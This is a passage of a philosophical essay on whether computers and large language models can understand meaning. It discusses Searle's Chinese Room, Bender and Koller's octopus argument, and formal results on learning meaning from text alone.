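Searle also makes a claim about *intentionality*, the philosophers' word for being about something. He writes that whatever intentionality computers appear to have is "solely in the minds" of the people who program and use them. This doesn't follow from the four steps above, because even if a program isn't enough to give a machine content, something else about the machine might be, such as its history or its connections to the things around it.

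### Does the whole room understand?

The best-known objection, the *systems reply*, is that the man in the room is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and symbols, do all the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The system would then contain nothing that wasn't in him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

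That answer too quickly treats what is true of the man as true of the processes inside him. A laptop can simulate a home computer from the 1980s. The simulated machine is entirely inside the laptop, but it runs out of memory at 64 kilobytes and the laptop doesn't. Similarly, a process inside the man might have properties that he lacks. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, argues that the original room contains two separate causal systems, the man's brain and the changing marks on paper, and that we should expect two minds. But this depends on the idea that minds arise from causal organisation, which he calls plausible but not obvious.

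Searle replies that the man's English-speaking part knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the supposed Chinese-speaking part knows only that one squiggle follows another. He adds that the only reason to think this part understands is that it gives the right answers, and the dispute is about whether right answers are enough. He is right that the systems reply gives no independent evidence of understanding, but the man's ignorance isn't good evidence that the system doesn't understand, either.

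Picturing a man leafing through a rule book also makes it hard to judge a system as large as a modern language model. For each token, the largest Llama 2 does roughly one multiplication and one addition with each of its 70 billion parameters. A person doing one of these operations per second would need about 4,400 years to produce a single token. Searle's argument doesn't depend on speed, but few people can reliably intuit what such a process would or wouldn't understand.

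In *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, Havlík (2023) treats the success of neural networks as empirical evidence against Searle. This success can't refute Searle's argument, because he granted perfect performance from the beginning. He also extended the argument to networks by imagining a "Chinese gym", a hall full of English speakers who each do the work of one node. Havlík also argues that even mechanical rule-following involves a minimal kind of semantic content, since a computer has to identify a symbol as that symbol before it can apply a rule. But by that standard a machine that sorts coins by size has content too, and this doesn't help explain how a symbol could be about hamburgers.

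### A wall that runs a word processor

The Chinese Room assumes that a computer manipulates symbols. Searle drops this assumption in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, also from 1990. He argues that computation means manipulating symbols such as 0 and 1, but nothing in physics makes a thing a 0 or a 1. An engineer can use 4 volts for one and 7 volts for the other, and the philosopher Ned Block described a logic gate made of cats, mice and cheese. A carburettor couldn't be made of pigeons, because it has to produce a particular physical effect. On Searle's account, a computer can be made of almost anything, because being a computer depends on someone treating its states as symbols.

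John Searle gives the example of the wall behind him. Its molecules move in so many ways that some pattern in their movements must match the structure of WordStar, a word-processing program of the time. By the textbook definition of computation, the wall is therefore running WordStar, and a big enough wall is running every program, including any that a brain runs.

Chalmers sets out to answer a more detailed argument of this kind by Hilary Putnam. A turnstile illustrates both the argument and his answer. A coin unlocks it, and a push from someone walking through locks it again. If it starts locked and receives a coin, a push and another coin, it goes through the sequence locked, unlocked, locked, unlocked. An observer could also note the exact physical state of a rock, which never repeats, in four successive minutes, and label the first and third states "locked" and the second and fourth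 "unlocked". Under these labels, the rock has gone through the same sequence as the turnstile.

Chalmers objects that a program also specifies what would happen in cases that don't come up. A locked turnstile, for example, stays locked when someone pushes it. Suppose we count a tap on the rock as a push. If someone taps the rock in the first minute, it will still reach much the same state in the second minute as it would have without the tap, and we have labelled that state "unlocked". The labels fit the one run they were made for, but the rock doesn't have the turnstile's structure.

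Chalmers shows that this condition isn't quite enough. An object that contains a reliable clock and a dial with enough settings meets it for every machine that takes no input. Adding a dial and a complete record of past inputs to a system makes it meet the condition for every machine that gives the same outputs in response to the same inputs. He therefore adds that a computation's state must have several parts, each in its own region of the physical system, and that the parts must affect one another as the program specifies. A memory of 20 on-off switches has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible states, and the wall would have to go to the right next state from every one of them. A thousand-step run tests at most a thousand of these states. The unwanted cases that still meet the definition are extremely large. One with three parts would triple in size at every step, so after 100 steps it would be 3¹⁰⁰,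 or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, times its original size. Chalmers admits that his definition should exclude these cases too, and leaves that problem open.

Searle had already conceded that a tighter definition could probably rule out the wall. He thought it would make no difference, because a physical state would still count as a symbol only relative to an observer. Block's two voltages show how much of this is true. Here is one gate under two readings:

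| Voltages in | Voltage out | If 7 volts is 1 | If 4 volts is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| 4 and 7 | 4 | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| 7 and 4 | 4 | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 7 and 7 | 7 | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

On the first reading, the gate computes "and", since it gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. On the second, it computes "or". The gate's behaviour doesn't depend on the observer, and neither does what it would do with inputs it never receives. An observer can't make it add or play chess, but nothing in the gate settles whether it computes "and" or "or". Chalmers accepts that one system can implement several computations and doesn't consider this a problem, because there is still a fact about which ones it implements. Shagrir, in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, thinks such cases undermine the idea that running the right computation is enough for having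 a mind.

Searle similarly exaggerates about the symbols in the Chinese Room. He imagines getting bored and reading them as chess moves, while a woman at the window reads them as stock market predictions, and says that there is no limit to such readings. That is true if readers can invent the code as they go along, but suppose the chess player has to fix it in advance. There are 64 × 63 = 4,032 ways to pick a starting square and a finishing square, and only about 35 are legal moves in a typical position. If the code matched symbols to moves at random, the chance of ten legal moves in a row would be about 1 in 4 × 10²⁰. Requiring a fixed code therefore rules out nearly all readings, though, as with the gate, more than one may remain.

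Some philosophers doubt that what a system would have done with different inputs can matter so much. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) replies to Chalmers that every open physical system at least goes through the same sequence of states as any given program does on a given input. He concludes that a system's functional organisation can't explain feelings. It does seem odd that how something feels now could depend on what would have happened with different inputs, but it is less odd for content to depend on this. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees shows the right figure in a room that happens to be at 20, but it isn't measuring the temperature, because it would also show 20 in a freezer.

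### The robot and the dictionary

If internal structure can't settle what a computer's states are about, connecting it to the world might help. The *robot reply* is to put the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols have causes and effects outside it. Searle notes that anyone who gives this reply already concedes that manipulating symbols isn't enough. He then imagines himself inside the robot in place of the computer. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he hands out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before.

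This again relies on the man's ignorance, which is weak evidence about the robot. No single neuron in a person's visual system knows that its signals come from the eyes. And if one symbol comes up whenever a hamburger is in front of the camera, that connection exists however outside observers interpret the symbol, though it may not amount to understanding.

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, accepts the Chinese Room argument. He writes that a computer's symbols, like the words in a book, are "parasitic on the meanings in our heads", but he thinks the right connection to the world could make their meaning belong to the system itself. His example is a person who tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. The entry for "zebra" leads to the characters for "horse" and "stripes", whose entries lead to still more characters. Learning Chinese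 this way as a second language would be very hard but perhaps not hopeless. People who decipher ancient scripts manage something similar by drawing on a first language, experience of the world and guesses about what the writers wrote about. Harnad thinks it would be impossible for someone with no first language, even with access to the whole of Chinese literature.

His remedy has three stages:

1. *Iconic representations* are internal copies of the patterns that things cast on the senses. By comparing them, a system can tell two horses apart and judge how alike they are.
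2. *Categorical representations* keep only the features that reliably separate horses from whatever might be confused with them, such as mules and donkeys. A neural network could learn these features from examples paired with names.
3. *Symbolic representations* combine the names. If "horse" and "stripes" are both grounded in this way, "zebra" can be defined as a horse with stripes, and someone who has never seen a zebra could recognise one at first sight.

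Harnad thinks that the symbols have meaning of their own once they combine systematically and the system can use them to pick out, identify and describe the things they stand for, though he admits that even this doesn't guarantee subjective meaning. He doesn't claim that the first two stages have meaning. An icon of a horse no more means a horse than a camera image does, and a name that a system reliably gives to horses is only a label until the system can combine it with other names into statements.

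Searle could object that a digital camera only supplies more symbols, but a more important limitation here is that the network learns which features go with "horse" from people who already use the word. In a Welsh-speaking house it would learn "ceffyl" for the same animals. Harnad's scheme could connect a machine's symbol to horses without anyone having to interpret the machine, but the choice of word would still come from a community of speakers.

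William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher, thinks that relations among symbols are enough for meaning. Semantics is usually understood as a relation between two domains, the symbols and the things they stand for. *What Did You Mean by That?* (Rapaport, 2002) proposes putting both domains inside one system. A machine in Revere's position might store one marker for each lantern signal and one for each route. The code would then be a set of links among the machine's own four markers, and so a matter of syntax. Rapaport thinks that brains do the same, since a person's concepts and perceptions are both patterns of firing neurons. If we always understand one domain in terms of another, the process has to stop somewhere. Rapaport thinks it stops at a domain we understand just by being used to handling its symbols, as a pupil can solve equations by rule without picturing a pair of scales.

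If this is right, Searle's third premise is false, and people and machines understand in the same way. But the links among the four markers don't determine what the markers stand for outside the machine. The links would be the same if the markers for the land and sea routes each stood for the other route. Rapaport thinks we don't need an external point of view to explain thinking, but we do need one to explain why "the British are coming by land" is false when they come by sea. People need a connection to the world for that as much as machines do.

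### Is human content any more original?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett challenges the assumption in Searle's comparison that people's thoughts have a special kind of content. He describes a drinks machine built to accept US quarters. A quarter puts the machine into a state, Q, that makes it accept the coin. Some worthless metal discs also put it into Q, which counts as a mistake. Someone then takes the machine to Panama and uses it for quarter-balboas, which have the same weight, thickness, diameter and composition as US quarters. The balboas also put it into Q, but now they are the right coins and US quarters are the wrong ones, although nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett thinks that only the purposes of its designers, owners and users make it a detector of one coin or the other.

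Searle could agree with all of this, but Dennett then applies the same reasoning to people. Natural selection, in effect, designed human bodies to preserve genes, and our internal states have their functions, and hence their contents, because of that history. If two accounts of a state's function are equally well supported, there is no further fact about which is correct. For example, a tribe calls the explosive marsh gas it sometimes encounters "glug", and all of it so far has been methane. The tribe then encounters acetylene and calls that "glug" too. Dennett doubts that anything in the tribe's past settles whether "glug" meant methane or any gas of that general kind, and so whether the tribe has made a mistake.

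The example shows that human content can be indefinite at the edges, but there are still some facts about it. "Glug" plainly doesn't mean cattle, for instance. And if human content comes from natural selection, it is derived from a process that has no mind and interprets nothing, so no observer assigned it. A machine might then also get content without an observer, perhaps because training selected its internal states for what they do. Dennett's argument therefore narrows the gap between people and machines, but it also undermines the claim that a machine's content can exist only in the minds of its programmers and users.

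Eliminativists about content go further and hold that nothing, including human thought, has content of its own. The philosopher Alex Rosenberg argues that a thought about Paris is an arrangement of neurons, and that one lump of matter can't be about another just because of how it is arranged. A red octagon at a junction is about stopping because drivers interpret it. If neurons needed interpreting too, other neurons would have to do it, and still others would have to interpret those. Freestone takes a similar view. If they are right, people and machines don't differ in this respect, because neither has content of its own.

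Searle mentions this position among the objections to his argument, but considers it obvious that mental contents exist. A common retort is that if no thought is about anything, the eliminativist's own theory isn't about anything either. An eliminativist can answer that stating the theory still changes people's brains for the better, but it is hard to explain "better" without mentioning accuracy, which is a semantic notion. Rosenberg's regress assumes that matter could get content only from an interpreter, but Harnad and Dennett both suggest other sources. Unless those suggestions fail, the regress gives neither of them a reason to give up content.

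Eliminativism doesn't support the view that observers give machines their meaning, either. If people's thoughts have no content, people have no content to give machines. That leaves only how people behave towards signs and things, which is what Freestone means by "semantics" in robotics.

### Observers and users

Searle writes as if the people who program, use and interpret a computer all played the same role in giving its symbols meaning. Diamant's observers, who share semantics by agreement, also seem to be both onlookers and users. This makes it easy to confuse the claim that a sign means whatever an outside observer takes it to mean with the claim that its meaning is a convention among the people who use it.

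A meaning can be conventional without an outside observer assigning it. The lantern code works because the sexton and Revere both act on it, and it would still work if nobody else were watching. Likewise, English words have meaning among English speakers without anyone who doesn't speak English interpreting them.

Observers can also assign meanings without any convention. For example, someone can decide that a wall is running WordStar and change their mind the next day without affecting anyone who relies on the wall.

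Dennett's drinks machine has users as well as outside observers. The quarter-balboa is money in Panama because people there accept it from one another. An American tourist who assumes the machine takes US quarters may call every quarter-balboa in its cash box a fake. The tourist can interpret the machine that way but would be wrong about what it detects, and the owner can show this by spending the coins.

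## Can meaning be learned from text alone?

Searle gave the man in the room a finished rule book and didn't ask how it was written, but a language model has to learn its rules from examples of text. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University, argue that text alone can't teach a system what language means (Bender and Koller, 2020). According to Quanta Magazine (2025), researchers' arguments about meaning and understanding came to a head with this paper.

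### A relation with one side missing

Bender and Koller define meaning in terms of *communicative intents*, which are what people want to convey or get done by speaking. Someone who says "Open the window!" wants a window open. Meaning is a relation M ⊆ E × I, where E is the set of expressions in a language and I is the set of communicative intents. M contains each pair (e, i) in which people can use the expression e to evoke the intent i. To understand an expression is to work out i from e. The intent always concerns something outside language, though this can be a bank account or an imaginary world.

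Conventional meaning is a second relation, C ⊆ E × S, which pairs each expression with a standing meaning s that is the same in every context. Bender and Koller leave open what s is, requiring only that it have an interpretation, such as a way of testing its truth against a model of the world. Hearers use C to work out M, like the flatmate who is told where the dog is standing and realises that it needs a walk. Sometimes the conventions of English help very little, as when a photographer asks for "a Napoleon" and wants the sitter to tuck a hand inside their coat.

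The argument then goes as follows:

1. M and C both connect forms to something that isn't form.
2. A language model, by which Bender and Koller mean any system trained only to predict strings, has only forms in its training data.
3. Forms alone don't carry enough information for a learner to work out either relation.
4. So a system trained only on form has "a priori no way to learn meaning".

Bender and Koller argue that this holds in principle, however much text a model is trained on. They accept that models learn "some reflection of meaning", such as which words are similar. The third step is the contentious one. Bender later defended the idea behind it to TIME, saying that anyone who hopes a system will learn what isn't in its training data is "expecting magic".

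### The octopus

Bender and Koller illustrate the argument with two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and type messages to each other over an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see either island, but it is good at detecting statistical patterns, and in time it learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A itself, pretending to be B.

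O handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. O doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, so it couldn't build one. But it may have noticed that these words occur in the same contexts as "nails" and "mangos", and that B often answered messages about those with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that. A may accept the reply, but only because she makes sense of it herself. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to turn them into a weapon. O has no useful answer, and A would notice the deception if she survived.

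The octopus is in the same position as the outsider who saw the lanterns but never the attacks. Nothing that comes down the cable pairs the word "coconut" with a coconut. If the people on a second pair of islands used "coconut" for some other fruit but sent exactly the same messages, the octopus would learn exactly the same things there. It is therefore hard to dispute the argument's claim that the octopus can't have learned which fruit the word refers to.

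Bender and Koller also predict that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test", whereas Searle granted his room perfect answers. They tried the bear emergency on GPT-2, a text-only model that OpenAI released in 2019. One of its answers was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. Asked to continue "Three plus five equals", it gave seven in one attempt and six in another. They wrote that such sums were beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, beyond "any pure LM".

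Bender and Koller were wrong about arithmetic. *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the debate, reports that the blogger Gwern Branwen tried some of their prompts on GPT-3, the next model in the series. It got the sums right and, with some coaxing, gave reasonable-sounding advice about the bear. Bender replied that the story was about what was missing from O's input, not whether O could fool A. That is a fair defence of the octopus story, but not of the claim about arithmetic, which she and Koller had offered as a case where a system must interpret language in an external world. Either GPT-3 had learned some of that interpretation from text, or arithmetic doesn't require it.

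A model's failures don't settle much either, because it might have the information needed for a true answer and still give a false one that is more likely as text. GPT-2 was trained to continue web pages, many of which contain jokes, stories and mistakes. The essay notes that people tend to write about what is unusual, so "pigs fly" may be a more common phrase than "pigs walk".

Bender and Koller also argue that people keep coming up with new things to say, so O would have to memorise infinitely many replies. That would be true if O could only look up old answers, like Ned Block's imaginary machine "Blockhead", which retrieves every reply from an enormous stored list. Millière and Buckner argue that language models do more than this, because they can blend patterns from their training text into new outputs.

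### Code without its outputs

In another example, Bender and Koller imagine training a model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, without a compiler or any sample inputs and outputs. They take the meaning of a program to be the function from its inputs to its outputs. Someone then asks the model to run a program. In Java, the symbol % gives the remainder after division, so 17 % 5 is 2. The training code shows where programmers use %, but not what happens when a computer executes it.

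Real code also contains *unit tests*, short checks that state what a program should produce from a given input. Bender and Koller reply that a learner could use these only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them, but this seems wrong. Suppose the code includes many lines like "remainder(17, 5) == 2". If the five possible answers are equally common, a model that has learned only that these lines end in a number from 0 to 4 has a prediction loss of log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, per answer, while a model that computes the remainder has almost none. Training therefore favours computing the remainder, even if nobody has told the model what a test is.

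Java is an easier case than English because a program's inputs and outputs are often strings, which can themselves appear in the text. English often refers to things that can't, such as dogs. So Bender and Koller add an example in which a model learns from English text and, separately, from a huge collection of unlabelled photographs. The model must then say how many dogs are jumping in a photograph. The text may describe dogs at length, and thousands of the photographs may show them, but nothing in the data links particular descriptions to particular photographs. Bender and Koller call the test "ridiculous" and say the important point is why it is impossible.

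They also concede that some text datasets go beyond form, such as those in which people have marked one sentence as "entailed" by another. This is a problem for their second step. The model receives "entailed" as just another string, and ordinary prose is full of phrases like "therefore", "in other words" and "that doesn't follow", which give the same kind of information less reliably. If the labels count as evidence about meaning, it is hard to see why these phrases don't.

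### The company a word keeps

The idea of learning meaning from text is much older than language models. The linguist Zellig Harris proposed in 1954 that we can infer a word's meaning from the contexts in which it occurs, which is now known as the *distributional hypothesis*. In 1957, J. R. Firth summed it up in the slogan "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." The following table gives invented counts of how often three words share a sentence with four others:

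| | vet | fur | lead | palm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **dog** | 6 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| **cat** | 6 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| **coconut** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8 |

We can treat each row as a vector and measure how similar two words are by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. For "dog" and "cat", we multiply the matching entries and add them up: 6 × 6 + 4 × 6 + 5 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 65. We then divide by the lengths of the two vectors, √77 and √73, which gives about 0.87. For "dog" and "coconut", the result is only 0.06. A program that has never encountered a dog can therefore work out that "dog" is more like "cat" than like "coconut". The vectors in a language model come from prediction rather than simple counts, but they reflect the same sort of pattern.

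If we replaced every word in the table with a number, the similarities would be the same. The table shows that two of the words are alike, but not that either is the name of an animal. Bender (2024) grants in *What we can do with what we know about how language works* that similar distributions are a clue to similar meanings, but adds that they also reflect people's biases and amount to "nothing like understanding".

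Still, the counts aren't arbitrary. People write "dog" near "lead" because they walk dogs on leads and because they follow the English conventions for both words. If they spoke Swapped English, where "dog" means cat and "cat" means dog, the count of 5 under "lead" would belong to "cat". Someone who already knew what "lead" meant could tell from the counts which language they spoke. On Lewis's theory, speakers try to say only what is true in their language, so what they write depends partly on the facts, and text is a record of how they use the language. The ten equally common lantern signals fitted every possible code, but the uneven statistics of English rule out a great many interpretations.

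Bender and Koller answer that the slogan "meaning is use" is about how people use language in the world to convey their intents, not about how words are distributed in a body of text. That may be right, but the distribution is still evidence of how people use words. They say themselves that whatever O learned reflects A and B's intents. So the amount of text probably matters. A single message about a coconut could be about almost any object. Thousands of messages saying that coconuts grow on palms, have hairy shells and float would leave far fewer candidates, and any rival interpretation would have to change the meanings of "palm", "shell" and "float" as well. How far more text can narrow the candidates is partly a mathematical question, and researchers have proved theorems about it.

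Research on children gives the argument less support than Bender and Koller suggest. They cite findings that infants learning English picked up distinctions between Mandarin speech sounds from brief contact with a speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio, and that Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it. But television often shows things while people talk about them, so a lack of pairings between words and things can't easily explain these failures. Speech sounds are also part of form, which Bender and Koller think a learner can get from form alone. The studies suggest that young children need contact with people to learn a language, but they don't show what information text contains.

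### Meaning without reference

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that the octopus story assumes that reference determines meaning. "Justice" has no obvious referent. People can understand the phrase "aphid-sized accordion" even though nobody has seen one. San Francisco has no king, but we can reason that if it had one, he would live in the Presidio. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, yet people once used the two names without knowing this.

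Piantadosi and Hill's longest example is "postage stamp". A stamp could be made of clear glass, too small to see or larger than a house, and intelligent ants might use scents as stamps. Nobody who learns the term has considered all these possibilities, so Piantadosi and Hill conclude that the set of things it refers to can't determine the concept. In their view, what matters is its conceptual role, which is roughly that people pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter to have it delivered. When credit cards became a way of paying, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them. Similarly, most people who use f = ma can't say much about what force and mass ultimately are, but they know how force, mass and acceleration are related.

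If meaning is mostly conceptual role, we have to examine how a model's internal states relate to one another, and not just its training data, to decide whether the model has it. Piantadosi and Hill think a model can learn those relations from text because people's concepts helped to produce the text. They compare this to working out a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement. Physicists can sometimes even reconstruct the geometry of a multidimensional system from a record of a single changing quantity.

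Piantadosi and Hill also answer Bender's remark about magic with the example of AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its training data included no zinc ions, but it often arranges parts of a protein correctly around the place where one belongs. So a system can learn about something that isn't explicitly in its data, provided that the thing affected what is there. But AlphaFold's training data did include the positions of atoms in proteins, so it could infer a missing part of a structure from the rest. The octopus has no coconut, palm or beach to start from.

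Piantadosi and Hill's examples show that reference isn't the whole of meaning, but not that meaning can exist without it. They don't quite claim that it can, since they call reference an optional part of a word's role, relevant to some concepts and not to others. They also slightly misdescribe their opponents, Bender and Koller, who define meaning by communicative intents. Those intents can concern imaginary worlds, so the example of the king of San Francisco doesn't count against their definition.

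Piantadosi and Hill argue that a model's words have semantic intent because they come from internal states that have conceptual roles. They also think large models probably do some implicit planning when they produce a sentence. But Bender and Koller were asking for a speaker who wants the window open, and an internal state can have the right relations to "window" and "open" without involving any desire.

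### What is the whole network about?

A more serious limitation of conceptual roles is that terms for different things can have the same role, as f = ma illustrates. A force of 6 newtons on a mass of 2 kilograms produces an acceleration of 3 metres per second per second, and 6 volts across an ideal coil with an inductance of 2 henries makes the current rise by 3 amperes per second. Voltage, inductance and the rate at which the current rises are related just as force, mass and acceleration are. A student who had learned only the equation and how to rearrange it could solve every problem of either kind without knowing whether the answers were about moving bodies or electric circuits.

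Piantadosi and Hill could reply that "force", unlike "voltage", is also connected to pushing, weight and tired arms. But those words get their roles from other words too. Piantadosi and Hill say that the right relationships between concepts let a person work out what a concept refers to, as with the postage stamp. That works for someone who can already recognise letters and payments. If the octopus learned the role of "postage stamp", it could say that stamps go on letters, but it would be no closer to finding either. A separate question is whether a network as large as English could match the world in only one way, and some researchers think it could.

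The philosopher Diego Marconi distinguishes two abilities that people normally acquire together. *Inferential competence* is the ability to connect words with one another by defining them, paraphrasing them and drawing conclusions. *Referential competence* is the ability to apply words to things. Someone who has read that a lurcher is a greyhound crossed with another breed can infer that lurchers are dogs and probably run fast, but may not recognise one in the park. A toddler can point at a lurcher and say "dog" without being able to define the word.

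The two sides often cite evidence about different abilities. Piantadosi and Hill cite models that answer factual questions, extend stories and solve reasoning problems, which mainly require inferential competence. Bender and Koller's photograph test requires referential competence. Text gives a learner a great deal of evidence for inferential competence but no direct evidence for referential competence. Since the conventional meaning of "dog" includes both what follows from calling something a dog and which things the word applies to, a text-only model can learn part of it. The claim that such a model has "no way to learn meaning" is therefore too strong, unless we exclude inferential competence from meaning. Bender and Koller more or less exclude it when they describe what models learn as only a reflection of meaning.

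### Pictures and ratings

Bender and Koller argued only that machines can't learn meaning from text alone. In 2020 they wrote that if developers add some kind of grounding data to the text, a system could conceivably learn meaning to the extent that those data represent communicative intent. Their examples included photographs, records of where people look, and conversations labeled as successful or not.

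Developers have since trained many models on images paired with text. A photograph of a dog with the caption "our dog at the beach" is the same kind of evidence as a lantern signal seen together with the attack that followed. The second step of the argument is false for a model trained on such pairs, so the conclusion doesn't follow for that model. Such a model may still learn much of what words mean from text. Google's image generator Imagen uses a language model that learned from text alone and stayed fixed while the rest of the system learned to make pictures. *Imagen and Meaning* (2022) compares this to an octopus that reads about colours underwater for years, then comes to the surface, sees one example and can apply all its colour words. It says the octopus learned the meaning of "lavender" "partly underwater, and partly on land." It adds that Imagen performed better with a larger language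 model, which suggests that the learning from text matters.

In an interview published in *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), Bender still says that large language models involve "form only" and that their training data are "literally sequences of letters". This is true of text-only models before post-training, but not of models that also learned from captioned pictures. In the same passage she warns that people will overestimate whatever connection between text and images a model really has, because they can't help making sense of language. According to the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), she argued at a public debate that year that a chatbot makes sense only because its users make sense of what it produces. A's reaction to "Cool idea, great job!" shows why the warning should be taken seriously. The warning is a reason to test such models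 carefully, but it doesn't show in advance that they must fail.

More recently, she has emphasized what people do with words beyond their conventional meaning. In *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, Bender (2026) argues that "the meaning is not in the text" and that working out the standing meaning is only the first step. In one of her examples, A is wondering whether to take an umbrella and asks if it is raining. B says yes. A concludes that B thinks she should take the umbrella, and B replies, "I didn't say that." To follow this exchange, a listener has to track what each person wants and has committed to. This part of the original argument concerns M, and captioned photographs do little to answer it, since they can show what "umbrella" applies to without showing what B was trying to do by saying yes.

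The ratings used in post-training have nearly the opposite strengths. A person's ranking of two answers provides at most one bit, but it depends on what that person wanted. It is therefore some evidence about communicative intent, much like the conversations marked for success that Bender and Koller had in mind. By marking down "Dogs are reptiles", raters can teach a text-only model more about how the two words are related, but they can't teach it to find the dog in a photograph. Bender and Koller's point about picking out dogs and coconuts therefore still applies to such a model after post-training.

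## What has been proved about recovering meaning from text?

Bender and Koller doubted that a model could learn to run programs from code alone, even if the code included unit tests. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) studied this question mathematically in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. They proved that a learner with unlimited time and a perfect supply of such tests would succeed with some languages and fail with others.

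### Learning from tests

In their model, every expression in a language has a value in each context where it can occur. The context is the text on either side. In "2+6+4", "2+6" has the value 8, and its context is the "+4" to its right. The learner never receives a value and can only submit two expressions and a context to an *assertion oracle*, an imaginary device that reports whether the two have the same value there. The oracle stands in for an enormous body of text by people who mostly write true equations, and it is more reliable than any real text.

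To *emulate* a language, the learner must turn each expression into a finite representation after a finite number of queries to the oracle. A separate program then receives the representations of two expressions, along with a context, and must always correctly decide, without consulting the oracle, whether the expressions have the same value in that context. The learner doesn't know beforehand which language it faces, so the same method has to work for every language in a given class.

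A language is *strongly transparent* if every expression has the same value wherever it can occur. Sums are like this. Python isn't, because x can be 2 in one program and 5 in another, and neither is English, with words like "it" and "here". Merrill and colleagues proved that a learner can emulate every strongly transparent language. Their method takes only a few lines of Python, slightly simplified here:

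```python
def emulate(expression):
    for number, candidate in enumerate(all_strings()):
        if same_value(expression, candidate):
            return number
```

The function `all_strings` lists every possible string, shortest first, and `same_value` is the oracle. Given "2+6", the program tries each string in order until it reaches "8", the first with the same value, and returns that string's place in the list. Given "3+5", it stops at the same place. Two expressions therefore get the same number exactly when they have the same value. The search always ends, because the program will reach the expression itself if nothing earlier matches. It could take a long time, though, because ten digits and a plus sign can form about 26 billion ten-character strings.

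This learner finds out which expressions have the same value, but not what the value is. Suppose that each number were replaced by a different city, so that "2+6", "3+5" and "8" all referred to Cardiff. The oracle's replies would be the same. Merrill and colleagues accept this, and say that if meaning is a matter of picking out objects in the world, an ungrounded system plainly can't understand it. Their theorem is about part of what Marconi calls inferential competence, and it doesn't affect Bender and Koller's argument about referential competence.

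### A number that no test can settle

For languages that aren't strongly transparent, Merrill and colleagues constructed a case in which emulation is impossible. It uses programs like this one:

```python
def leq():
    return 1000 < M
print(leq())
```

M is a whole number or infinity that is fixed for each language but not defined by any program in it. Other programs replace 1000 with another number, and some print `True` directly. To emulate the language, the learner has to represent `leq()` and `True` in a way that shows whether they have the same value, for any number in that position.

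Suppose M is infinite, so `leq()` is always true. The learner has to stop after a finite number of queries. Suppose the largest number it has tried by then is 1,000. Every reply has been "same value". The replies would have been the same if M had been 1,001, so the learner would have produced the same representations. But when the number in the program is 1,001, `leq()` is true if M is infinite and false if M is 1,001, so the learner must be wrong about one of the two languages. Trying larger numbers doesn't help, since M could always be one more than the largest number tried.

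Merrill and colleagues describe M as something like a cryptographic key. They say they haven't proved anything about natural languages, but they think a similar result probably holds there. They sketch an English version: "There is a number. 1,000 is less than it."

The proof is sound, but it has little to do with the lack of grounding. Someone who could run these programs would see the outputs, which Bender and Koller said code leaves out, but still couldn't tell an infinite M from one just above the largest number they had tried. Merrill and colleagues point out that the theorem would also hold if the oracle compared what speakers intended. The obstacle is that finite evidence, whether text or anything else, can't settle infinitely many cases, and people also learn English from a finite number of examples.

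The result also depends on the learner finishing its queries before it knows which context will come up. If it could make one more query after seeing that the number was 5,000, that query would give it the answer. M must also be unlimited. If M were one of 1,024 known values, the learner could find it in ten queries by halving the possibilities each time.

### Models trained on true and false

Ordinary language models are neural networks trained on a body of text, which is very different from searching through all strings with an oracle that answers every query. In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) tested whether such models could still recover meaning. They used a small logical language with the symbols T and F, for true and false, combined with "and", "or" and "not". They generated 819 million training strings such as "(T and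 F) = (F or F)", where both sides have the same value. No string set an expression equal to a bare T or F.

Wu and colleagues trained a model with the same design as the smallest GPT-2 on these strings. They then froze it and trained a *probe*, a small classifier that takes the model's internal vectors as input, to decide whether two new expressions had the same value. The probe was right 98.8 per cent of the time. With an untrained model it did no better than chance, so its success depended on what the model had learned. The trained model could also evaluate expressions without a probe. When they compared the probabilities it gave to T and F in a blank, the more probable one was correct 97 per cent of the time. So a pure language model can learn to work out values from text alone, at least when the training text is this tidy.

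Accuracy depended heavily on how tidy the training text was. When the training strings never included an expression set equal to itself, accuracy was about 50 per cent, which is chance. Adding such strings raised it to 92.7 per cent, and also adding every equation in reverse order raised it to 98.8 per cent. True equations weren't enough on their own, because the text also had to show how "=" behaves. The result may not carry over to English, since people rarely write that a dog is a dog, though English contains plenty of other evidence about what "is" means.

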